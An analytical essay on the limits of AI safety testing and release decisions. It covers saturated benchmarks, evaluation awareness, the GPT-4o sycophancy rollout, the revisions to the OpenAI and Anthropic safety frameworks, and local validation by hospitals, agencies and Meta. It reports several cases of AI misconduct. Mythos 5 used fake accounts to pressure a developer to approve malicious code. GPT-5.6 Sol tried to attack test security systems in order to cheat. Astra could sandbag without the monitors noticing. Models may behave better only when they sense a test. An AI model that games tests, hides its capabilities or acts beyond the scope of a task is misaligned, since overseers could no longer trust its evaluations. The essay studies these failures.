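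OpenAI says that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. It also says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Assessors may publish their findings after the company removes confidential information. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach before the company fired him, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise". He has a grievance, but his complaint matches the published terms. Even so, the programme gives outsiders a view of training that no testing period before release offered, and it is too new to judge by its results.

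Evaluators may also not yet know how to make good use of more access. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to verify. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. She would rather companies first published more of their evidence, so that researchers can debate what counts as a good test. Until researchers work that out, an evaluator with a month and full access could still not know whether the model is safe to release.

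## AI test results that stop informing or binding a release

More testing time helps little if the results can't show whether a model is dangerous, or if nobody has to act on them. The first problem is like a refund test that still covers only cash after the shop has switched to vouchers. The second is like a manager releasing the software even though the refund test has found a real fault. Both problems occur in AI model testing, and they need different remedies.

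### When a model passes every test

Many tests of dangerous capabilities are meant to rule danger out. A model that can't answer basic questions about growing a virus presumably can't guide anyone through making a weapon, so a low score supports a release. A high score is much weaker evidence of danger, because answering questions is easier than making a weapon. Once models score near the maximum, the test is saturated and can't separate a safe model from a dangerous one.

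Anthropic described this problem in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026. Under the company's safety framework, a model crosses the AI R&D-4 threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Benchmark scores below a certain level were enough to rule this out, but Opus 4.6 had "roughly reached" that level. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on its staff's impressions of the model and a survey of 16 employees. None of those surveyed thought Opus 4.6 could do the job with current or near-future tools, and Anthropic concluded the model was below the threshold.

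METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes how much depended on those 16 people. Even if they had been a random sample of qualified staff, a unanimous answer would be compatible with about 17 percent of such staff disagreeing. They were also judging their own employer's product, although few outsiders know the job as well. The answer also depended on the tools they had in mind. Some thought Opus 4.6 could already replace an entry-level researcher if it had powerful enough supporting software, and an experimental version of that software more than doubled the model's score on one automated test.

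Anthropic's conclusion may well have been right, since its benchmarks used short tasks and a researcher's job takes months of coordinated work. But the company had chosen the scores in advance, and when the model reached them, Anthropic turned to a different kind of evidence instead of changing its decision. The risk was limited because Anthropic still prepared the report on possible sabotage by the model that crossing the threshold would have required, and already applied the required level of security.

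Opus 4.6 solved nearly all the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and Anthropic wrote that its current cybersecurity benchmarks could no longer track progress. A task counted as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded. A model with a 10 percent chance of solving a task on each attempt would pass by that measure 96 percent of the time, so a near-perfect score doesn't imply that the model hacks reliably. The measure is still a sensible gauge of danger, because a real attacker can also try 30 times.

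Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in its biology tests. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but these tests don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the trials end.

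The judgments have since become harder. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 placed Mythos 5 below the threshold for help with novel biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual refusals scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation, but the company said the test appeared saturated. A saturated test is a poor basis for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. But if models no longer score low and a developer can dismiss high scores because the test is too easy, no result can affect the release.

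When a model saturates a safety test, its developer can respond with harder tests rather than a lenient judgment. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company worried that the answers had been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Experts also had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system. After these tests, OpenAI concluded that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level in its framework.

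Tests saturate because models get better, not because of delivery pressure, but that pressure can affect how well a developer replaces or repairs saturated tests. Anthropic reported that its staff used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software testing it, analyse the results and fix problems, all "under time pressure". A misaligned model could use that work to influence its own evaluation. The company thought this unlikely with Opus 4.6, but warned that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

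### Scores that vary by chance

A test that is far from saturated can still mislead, because its score depends partly on luck. Models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same model may answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. The questions are also only a sample of those the testers could have asked.

If a model would answer a share *p* of all such questions correctly, its score on *n* independent questions will typically differ from *p* by about one standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a 100-question test and *p* = 0.75, the standard error is 4.3 percentage points, so about 95 percent of scores will fall between roughly 66 and 84 percent. If the danger threshold is 70 percent, this model is above it but will score below it on about one test in ten. Halving the standard error would take 400 questions.

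An AI test whose score varies between runs resembles a flaky software test, and developers face the same temptation to rerun it. Suppose a model must score below 70 percent on a 100-question test. It always gets 50 of the questions right and gets each of the other 50 right half the time. It averages 75 percent, but about 6 percent of runs come out below 70. A developer who runs the test five times and reports the lowest score has a 26 percent chance of getting under the threshold without changing the model.

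A team can often fix a flaky test, but some variation in evaluation results is normal, so testers have to average it out. Repeating the same questions averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but not the variation that comes from which questions the testers chose. In the example, averaging a very large number of runs would reduce the standard error from 4.3 to 2.5 points, and reducing it further would require new questions.

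Anthropic averaged most of Opus 4.6's general benchmark scores over five runs. It ran one set of 89 programming tasks 15 times, in three batches at different times. For dangerous capabilities, it tested several snapshots and considered all the scores, often using the highest. Picking the highest of several noisy scores overstates what a model can do, which is the safer error for this kind of test.

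Scores vary most on small specialist tests. The test that OpenAI built for Astra, for example, has 20 flaws to exploit. On a test of that size, the score of a model that can exploit half of all comparable flaws would have a standard error of 11 percentage points. A developer can remove the temptation to rerun a test by deciding how many runs to do and how to combine them before anyone sees a score.

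### Models that recognize a test

Averaging doesn't help if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. The payment software handles a refund the same way for a test as for a customer, unless somebody has deliberately programmed it otherwise. But a language model processes the whole scenario, and details such as an implausible company name or a conveniently visible password may lead it to classify the situation as probably a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

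Alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, are particularly vulnerable when the model detects signs that it is being tested. If an evaluation gives the model an opportunity to deceive someone, for example, the model can pass it up because of those signs.

For example, suppose that a model would misbehave in 1 percent of real tasks, but never when it suspects a test. If it suspected nothing, testers would see about 10 cases in 1,000 runs. If it suspected a test in 95 percent of those runs, they would see 0.5 cases on average and have about a 60 percent chance of seeing none. Doing ten times as many runs would give a more precise estimate of the 0.05 percent rate in tests, not the 1 percent rate in real tasks.

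A model can suspect a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's own figures for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity, and another model judged whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. It had in 43 percent of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. These figures exclude transcripts in which the model recognized the test but didn't act on it. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't correct the other results for it.

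Anthropic tried to measure how test awareness affected Opus 4.6's behaviour by suppressing the internal activity associated with recognizing a test and repeating the audits. It reported modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and little effect elsewhere, in a passage quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6* by Mowshowitz, the blogger behind thezvi. Mowshowitz agreed that awareness wasn't distorting the results much, but added "Yet". The method is imperfect, since suppressing part of a model's activity might change its behaviour for reasons unrelated to tests.

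When a model can recognize a test, a better result may not mean that the model has improved. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network, with internet access deliberately left on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. At one point it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models noticing the test. Models that behaved better only because they noticed the test could behave very differently after release.

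The same doubt applies to other good results. OpenAI gave its models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56 percent of tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra's result is reassuring if it believed the opportunity was real, but a model that recognized the trap could also have avoided cheating every time. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that when testers told Astra to underperform in evaluations, it could do so without the monitors noticing. In OpenAI's alignment tests overall, though, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

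Evaluation awareness weakens tests even without delivery pressure, so a longer testing window helps only if testers use it to make the scenarios more realistic. More realism can also put outsiders at risk. UK AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default, which protects outsiders but probably makes the exercises easier to tell from real work. Developers therefore also need evidence from after release. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* counts monitoring during use and incident investigation as parts of oversight, alongside audits before release.

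### The GPT-4o update that felt "slightly off"

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, despite having a warning about it. The update made the model markedly more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

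OpenAI's later review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes four kinds of checks before a release. Automated tests measured areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. Safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. Experienced staff talked with the model to see how it behaved, which OpenAI informally called vibe checks. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with reactions to the old one.

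The automated tests of OpenAI's update looked good, and the trial users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not call it sycophantic, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour explicitly discouraged it, but no test before release measured it.

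OpenAI then had to decide whether those impressions alone justified withholding the update. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it has since called "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about a day.

The favourable user reactions were weaker evidence than they seemed, because one of the trial's measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also added to the model's training signals. OpenAI thinks this addition probably contributed to the sycophancy, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. A model that has learned to please users should do well on these ratings, so the trial was likely to reward sycophancy. The expert testers were the only people in the process whose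 judgment didn't depend on the ratings.

Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting its metrics over its testers. The AI newsletter Interconnects is more sympathetic, noting that odd behaviour is common during development and hard to pin down, and that relying on qualitative judgments "feels risky". OpenAI had made several major updates to GPT-4o, and it would help to know how often testers had wrongly thought those updates slightly off. If they had complained about all of them, ignoring one more complaint would be easier to defend.

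OpenAI could have held the update for a few days to find out what felt wrong to the testers, without treating their impressions as proof of a fault. For instance, it could have shown both versions a series of bad business plans and compared the praise. A short delay does little harm compared with a fault that reaches hundreds of millions of people, so the check would have been worthwhile even if most such impressions revealed no fault.

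OpenAI doesn't mention a deadline in its account, so the incident isn't good evidence that delivery pressure caused the mistake. The testers hadn't lost any power either, since their impressions had never been a formal reason to stop a release. OpenAI promised changes meant to give those impressions more weight. It would formally approve a model's behaviour before each launch and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block the launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy and considered an extra trial phase with volunteers. These commitments are stricter than the old practice, though OpenAI doesn't specify in its review whose objection would be enough to block a launch.

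In the GPT-4o decision, good numbers outweighed experts' unease, while in the Opus 4.6 decision, staff impressions outweighed benchmark scores that no longer ruled out danger. Each choice may have been reasonable given the evidence, but both times the evidence that favored release prevailed. A developer could guard against this by deciding beforehand that either test scores or human judgment can delay a release until someone has explained why the two disagree.

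### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed in their rules

A developer can also keep its tests but change what the results require. Safety frameworks are mostly voluntary, and the companies that have to follow them also write and revise them.

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, let the company release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the low and medium levels, which OpenAI said had played no part in practice. A model that reaches "High" capability now needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs such safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them.

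The same revision added a clause that lets OpenAI lower its own requirements in the relevant area if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

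OpenAI argues that a competitor's unprotected model raises the risk for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can use the other model. This argument is reasonable for a single attacker who can choose freely between models, but less convincing when the models differ in capability or when each developer waits for the others to restore their safeguards. The condition that OpenAI's safeguards stay stronger than its competitor's also sets a very low floor if the competitor has almost none.

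Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, quoting the short version from OpenAI's announcement, "we may adjust our requirements". On its own, that quotation sounds looser than the policy because it leaves out the conditions, which OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists right after it. A less conspicuous passage may matter more, which says that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers, among other things, the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it decides whether the safeguards for any release are sufficient. A competitor's poor safeguards could therefore influence an ordinary release decision without the public acknowledgement that the clause requires.

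The revision also removed persuasion from the framework, a category that had covered the risk of models spreading disinformation. OpenAI argued that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) and that its usage rules would address it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the new version's clearer account of how tests and safeguards fit together and its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But the essay concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't specify how certain OpenAI must be that a safeguard works.

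#### Anthropic's conditional pause

Anthropic's original policy went further. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the company committed in 2023 to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. This commitment stayed in the policy through version 2.2.

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and states that it can't commit to the industry recommendations alone. It promises to delay its most capable models in two situations:

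- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument themselves. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

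This leaves out the case where several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards, which is when competition would put the most pressure on testing. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it may still pause then, but it hasn't promised to.

Anthropic gives three main reasons. Test results had proved too ambiguous to show when a model crosses a threshold. Governments had moved slowly, so binding rules for all developers were not close. Some safeguards at the higher levels might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose. It also argues that if one careful company paused while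 others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

The objection is that competition is the pressure such a policy has to withstand. Anthropic's own assessment of the old policy partly supports this, since the company credits the binding requirements with pushing it to develop better filters against help with chemical and biological weapons. Many of the new plans are public goals that Anthropic will grade itself on, and it hopes these will push its staff in the same way. They may, but the success it cites came from a requirement that could hold up a release.

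Version 3.0 weakened Anthropic's promises to stop, but it strengthened the requirements for explaining why the company went ahead. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that competitors already create, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, must both approve the report. Outside experts must review reports on the most capable models if the public version omits important information. Version 3.2 also allowed the trust to request such a review in other cases.

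### Telling learning from erosion

Some revisions are improvements, and a company that never changed its rules would keep using saturated tests. The timing of a change and the evidence for it help to distinguish learning from erosion. A change is easier to trust if it is made before the rule constrains the developer's work, when the developer has nothing immediate to gain. The best evidence concerns the danger itself, such as a finding that a test measures the wrong thing. Evidence that a rule is burdensome or that competitors ignore it may justify a change, but it doesn't show that the danger is smaller.

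Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of its revisions, which makes it possible to apply these questions to several changes besides the large one.

| Change | Was the old rule binding? | Reason or evidence given |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: longest interval between tests goes from three to six months | Yes, Anthropic had just missed it by three days | Short intervals led to rushed tests |
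| OpenAI, April 2025: clause on competitors | No, OpenAI judged that none of its models posed severe risks yet | A prediction about competitors |
| Anthropic, May 2025: security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | It first applied the same month | Misuse through the product is likelier than theft by staff |
| Anthropic, February 2026: pause becomes conditional | Not formally, but ruling out the next thresholds was becoming harder | Ambiguous tests, slow governments, competitors |
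| Anthropic, May 2026: new threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | Two weeks before the Mythos 5 system card | A closer match to the danger |
| OpenAI, August 2026: plan to revise the framework | Yes, Astra might have reached Critical | The Hugging Face breach and new test results |

A late revision can have a respectable reason, as the change to the testing interval shows. Anthropic's staff had used the three extra days to get better results from the model, and a rule that forces people to test badly every three months isn't worth keeping for its own sake. But the company responded to a three-day overrun by doubling the interval, when it could have hired more testers. Something similar happened at the British bank, where a busy period lowered the normal standard.

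OpenAI's clause on competitors meets the timing criterion but is weaker on evidence, because it was based on an event that hadn't happened. The clause isn't erosion as long as OpenAI doesn't use it. OpenAI justified releasing Astra by citing the model's own safeguards, not competitors' actions.

The February 2026 revision is the hardest to judge. Anthropic says that it acted before reaching the higher levels, and that it had not yet faced a situation in which pausing alone would do harm. But the old rule was close enough to matter. That same month, Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 to be below the next thresholds but wrote that confidently ruling them out was becoming increasingly difficult. The ambiguity of the tests is a real measurement problem, which justifies replacing fixed scores with a broader argument but not making a pause depend on competitors. For that change, Anthropic offers a prediction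 about how a race would go. This is a safety argument, so the revision isn't plainly erosion, but any company in a race could make the same argument at any time, and nobody can test it unless somebody pauses.

OpenAI's planned revision in 2026 shows that timing alone can't establish whether a change to a safety framework is a concession to delivery pressure. In April 2025 the company expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. It announced the planned update in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on 18 August 2026, eleven days after deciding that Astra might have reached that level. The plan came later than OpenAI had expected, but the accompanying measures, including wider monitoring and a temporary pause in some training, made its practice stricter. An organization under pressure to release a model would be unlikely to choose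 such measures to save time.

Companies often discover what is wrong with a rule only when they first have to follow it, so revising a rule shortly before applying it calls for better evidence but doesn't prove bad faith. For example, Anthropic revised its weapons threshold on 26 May 2026 and on 9 June judged, with unusual uncertainty, that Mythos 5 was below it. The revised wording may describe the danger better. Outsiders can see that the wording changed, because Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of most revisions and its *Risk Report* (2026) from August lists the new threshold among its policy changes. To show that the change didn't decide the outcome, a developer would have to assess the next model under both the old and new rules and publish both results.

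## What organizations check before they deploy someone else's AI

Most organizations that use AI did not build it. These organizations, called deployers, see little of the developer's testing beyond a system card or a sales document, and they usually can't repeat the tests. Suppose the online shop buys an AI assistant that reads complaints and decides on refunds. The supplier promises that the assistant gets 95 percent of cases right, but those cases came from other shops. The supplier may also replace the underlying model a month after the shop approves the assistant. Anyone who used ChatGPT at work in late April 2025 could have received the sycophantic version of GPT-4o without choosing it.

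Only the shop can find out how well the assistant handles the shop's own customers, for example by giving it last year's complaints and comparing its decisions with those of experienced staff. The shop also has to check the connection to its payment system, because the assistant might decide a refund correctly but enter it in the wrong currency. Somebody has to keep measuring the assistant's performance after launch. The American Heart Association (2025) warns that AI tools in hospitals may drift as clinical practice or the patients change, and the shop's assistant could get worse in the same way once the shop starts selling abroad.

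These checks erode when a deployer does less of them than it used to. For example, a shop might once have tested every new version of the model on a thousand complaints, but now test it on only fifty because the supplier updates the model every month. A deployer that has never made these checks has a dangerous gap, but erosion didn't cause it.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best data on organizations that deploy AI comes from hospitals. The best-known case is a model that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic patient records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

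Researchers usually grade such a model by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Epic's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, but researchers at Michigan Medicine got 0.63 on nearly 40,000 hospital stays, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. They left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened. This matters because the model used antibiotics as an input, and doctors learn nothing new from a score that rises after they prescribe antibiotics.

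Other hospitals could not simply adopt Michigan's figure in place of Epic's. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside results ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Part of the variation comes from differences in patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common.

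Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals can train on their own patients' records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems that had all tuned it locally. It performed better than the first version at every site. To compare the sites, the researchers set each alarm threshold so the model caught 60 percent of the sepsis cases they analysed.

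| Measure | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alarm threshold, on a scale from 0 to 100 | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Michigan would have missed more cases if it had copied Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's. Neither hospital could have learned this from Epic's AUROC, even though Epic's figures for the second version (0.83 to 0.86) were close to what the outside researchers found.

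The last row covers patients who developed sepsis within the first hour, before the hospital had a blood count, when Epic advises against relying on the score. If those cases count as missed, the model caught about 42 percent of Michigan's sepsis cases instead of 60 percent. Staff may recognize many of these patients without help, but a hospital that plans its staffing around the model needs to know about them.

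#### Checking before anyone relies on the model

Wong and colleagues measured the second version after the hospitals had switched it on. They would have preferred to run both versions silently first, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, did run the second version silently before deciding whether to use it. For over five months in 2024, the model scored patients every 15 minutes without showing clinicians the scores.

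*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a local check depends on its design. Across 198,494 visits, the model's AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three accepted definitions of sepsis the researchers used. With the definition that gave 0.89, the AUROC fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a lactate test, a common step when doctors suspect sepsis. A hospital in a hurry that had not settled on a definition beforehand could choose the 0.94 and truthfully report that it had validated the model locally.

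At one possible threshold, the model caught 82 percent of sepsis cases, and about one in nine of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Whether that is good enough depends on how many alarms the nurses can answer, which only the hospital knows. Dutta and colleagues found no drift during the five-month study, but that is a short time for patients or practice to change.

Hospitals have been slow to replace the first version. Epic told Wong and colleagues that, as of August 2025, 95 organizations were using the second version and more than 100 were still using the first, four years after the Michigan result. Local training takes staff and data, which may explain some of the delay. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports an average AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, based mostly on studies of the first version. Epic replied that it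 already advises customers to validate its models locally, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*.

### How many hospitals check

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) examines whether hospitals evaluate the predictive models they use, based on 2,425 hospitals' answers to the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey. Sixty-five percent used predictive models, and 79 percent of those got models from the company that supplied their patient-records software. Using their own data, 61 percent of the hospitals with models had evaluated them for accuracy and 44 percent for bias, such as more frequent errors for one group of patients.

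Hospitals were more likely to evaluate their AI models if they built their own, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system. Nong said in the University of Minnesota's *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases* that hospitals with fewer resources buy models "off the shelf", which may not suit local patients. The hospitals that most need a local check are therefore often least able to pay for one. Delivery pressure may add to the problem, but a hospital without a statistician would struggle to evaluate a model even with no deadline.

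In a second wave of the survey, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) found an overall increase rather than a decline (*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*).

| Hospitals that evaluated most or all of their models | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| For accuracy, all hospitals | 63% | 71% |
| For accuracy, members of a health system | 66% | 76% |
| For accuracy, independent hospitals | 44% | 41% |
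| For bias, all hospitals | 44% | 57% |
| For bias, members of a health system | 46% | 62% |
| For bias, independent hospitals | 30% | 31% |

The slight fall in accuracy checks at independent hospitals is weak evidence of erosion, because only about 170 of these hospitals in the 2024 survey used predictive AI and a difference of three points could easily be chance. It is clearer that they did not share in the improvement.

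The improvement may be smaller than it appears. The survey asks about evaluation with data from "your hospital or health system", so a group can test a model at its main hospital and every hospital in the group can answer yes. That test might be of little use to the smaller hospitals, given how much the sepsis model varied between sites. In 2024, 15 percent of respondents didn't know whether their hospital had evaluated its models for accuracy, and 21 percent didn't know whether it had evaluated them for bias. Nobody checked the other answers, and the Copenhagen recordings showed that a hospital's own records can be far too favourable.

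In 2024, the survey asked hospitals about monitoring after launch for the first time, so it can't show a trend yet. Fifty-eight percent said they monitored most or all of their models.

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) uses the same wave to examine which hospitals were adopting generative AI, such as software that drafts clinical notes. Among hospitals that already had predictive models, 40 percent of those that consistently did all three checks (accuracy, bias and monitoring) were using generative AI, compared with 61 percent of those that did only one. Of the hospitals that did none of the checks consistently, 28 percent were using it. Another 40 percent of the hospitals that did all three planned to start within a year, so careful hospitals may just take longer to adopt it. The pattern may also partly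 reflect the plans of a few large chains, because for-profit hospitals reported far more checks than others and most had not yet adopted generative AI.

#### Why a falling average need not mean erosion

Even two survey waves can't reliably distinguish missing checks from weakened ones, because the mix of hospitals changes. Suppose 100 hospitals use AI and 60 of them check it. A year later, 40 more have adopted AI, and 10 of those check it. The share that checks has fallen from 60 to 50 percent, although no hospital has stopped checking. The share can also rise while some hospitals drop their checks. If the same 100 hospitals use AI a year later, and 10 of the original 60 have stopped checking while 30 others have started, the share rises to 80 percent.

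To learn whether checks are shrinking, researchers would have to follow the same hospitals over time and ask what each evaluation involved, since a hospital that cuts its trial from five months to two weeks would still say that it evaluates its AI. The American Hospital Association (2026) kept its questions about AI in this year's survey, so a longer series is possible. The answer matters because a small hospital that never had a check needs money, expertise or a shared testing service, while one that has let its check shrink needs someone with the authority to defend it when the next launch is late.

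### Government agencies and the label that triggers a test

US federal agencies only have to test an AI system before deployment if they classify its use as "high-impact". The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a large hospital system, applied this label to an AI scribe that drafts clinical notes, but not to two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, although staff also used those for clinical work.

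The department's inspector general examined the chat tools between October 2025 and February 2026 for its *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). VA leaders compared the tools to search engines and stressed that users were responsible for what they did with them. The comparison is fair when someone looks up a definition, but less convincing when a doctor pastes the output into a patient's record, where a mistake could influence later treatment just as an error by the scribe could. The department also could not measure how widely staff used the tools for care, and it had no mechanism for reporting safety events linked to AI-generated notes.

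VA mainly never established this check, rather than letting it erode, but there is some sign that pressure played a part. FedScoop, a government technology news site, reports the inspector general's finding that efforts to cut "unnecessary levels of bureaucratic oversight" may have added vulnerabilities. Nextgov's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026) reports that VA agreed to evaluate the tools as high-impact and to include AI risks in its patient safety programmes, and agreed in principle to review how it oversees them. According to Healthcare Innovation's *VA OIG Report Highlights Governance Issues With AI Chat Tools*, VA has also arranged for staff to report AI-related events through an existing patient safety system.

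Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the required safeguards in place for high-impact uses of AI or shut those uses down. When FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done, some had met the requirements, some had reclassified their uses and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. Reclassifying a tool would be erosion if the agency did it because the tests wouldn't be ready by April, but not if a closer look showed that the tool only sorts office mail. An outsider would need the agency's written reasons and a description of what the tool does to know which had happened.

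Agencies also lose what they learn about testing. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in 2026 that four agencies, including VA and the Department of Defense, were not prepared to share lessons from buying AI, such as which testing requirements to write into a contract, and that their policies did not require them to collect any. According to ExecutiveGov's account of the audit, some purchases start with a vendor's offer before the agency has defined a need. The agency then has no clear standard to test the product against.

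### Meta replaces most of its human reviews

Meta, by contrast, had established risk reviews and then handed them to AI. The reviews cover Meta's own products, not software it buys, but the change is among the best-documented of its kind at a large company.

For years, human reviewers had to approve new features for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp before launch, looking for threats to privacy, harm to minors and the spread of false content. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported from internal documents that Meta would automate up to 90 percent of these assessments. A product team now fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" listing risks and requirements. The team itself then confirms that it has met the requirements. People review a project if it involves new risks or the team asks them to.

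Meta answered that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people still handled "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. But the documents showed that it was considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people and violent content. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, pointed out that the company judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Katie Harbath, who spent a decade at Facebook, thought automation could remove duplicated work, provided people still checked the system.

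In October 2025, Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organization, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). Meta was already using AI to review low-risk updates, which people audited later. Such audits can improve the review system, but if a feature has already launched, they come too late to stop it.

Meta's privacy chief has since declared the change a success in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta* (Protti, 2026), writing that "the results are clear" and that the company now finds risks earlier and applies safeguards more consistently. These are real safety arguments, and a tired reviewer with a long queue could well miss things that software would catch. But Protti gives no figures for missed risks before or after the change.

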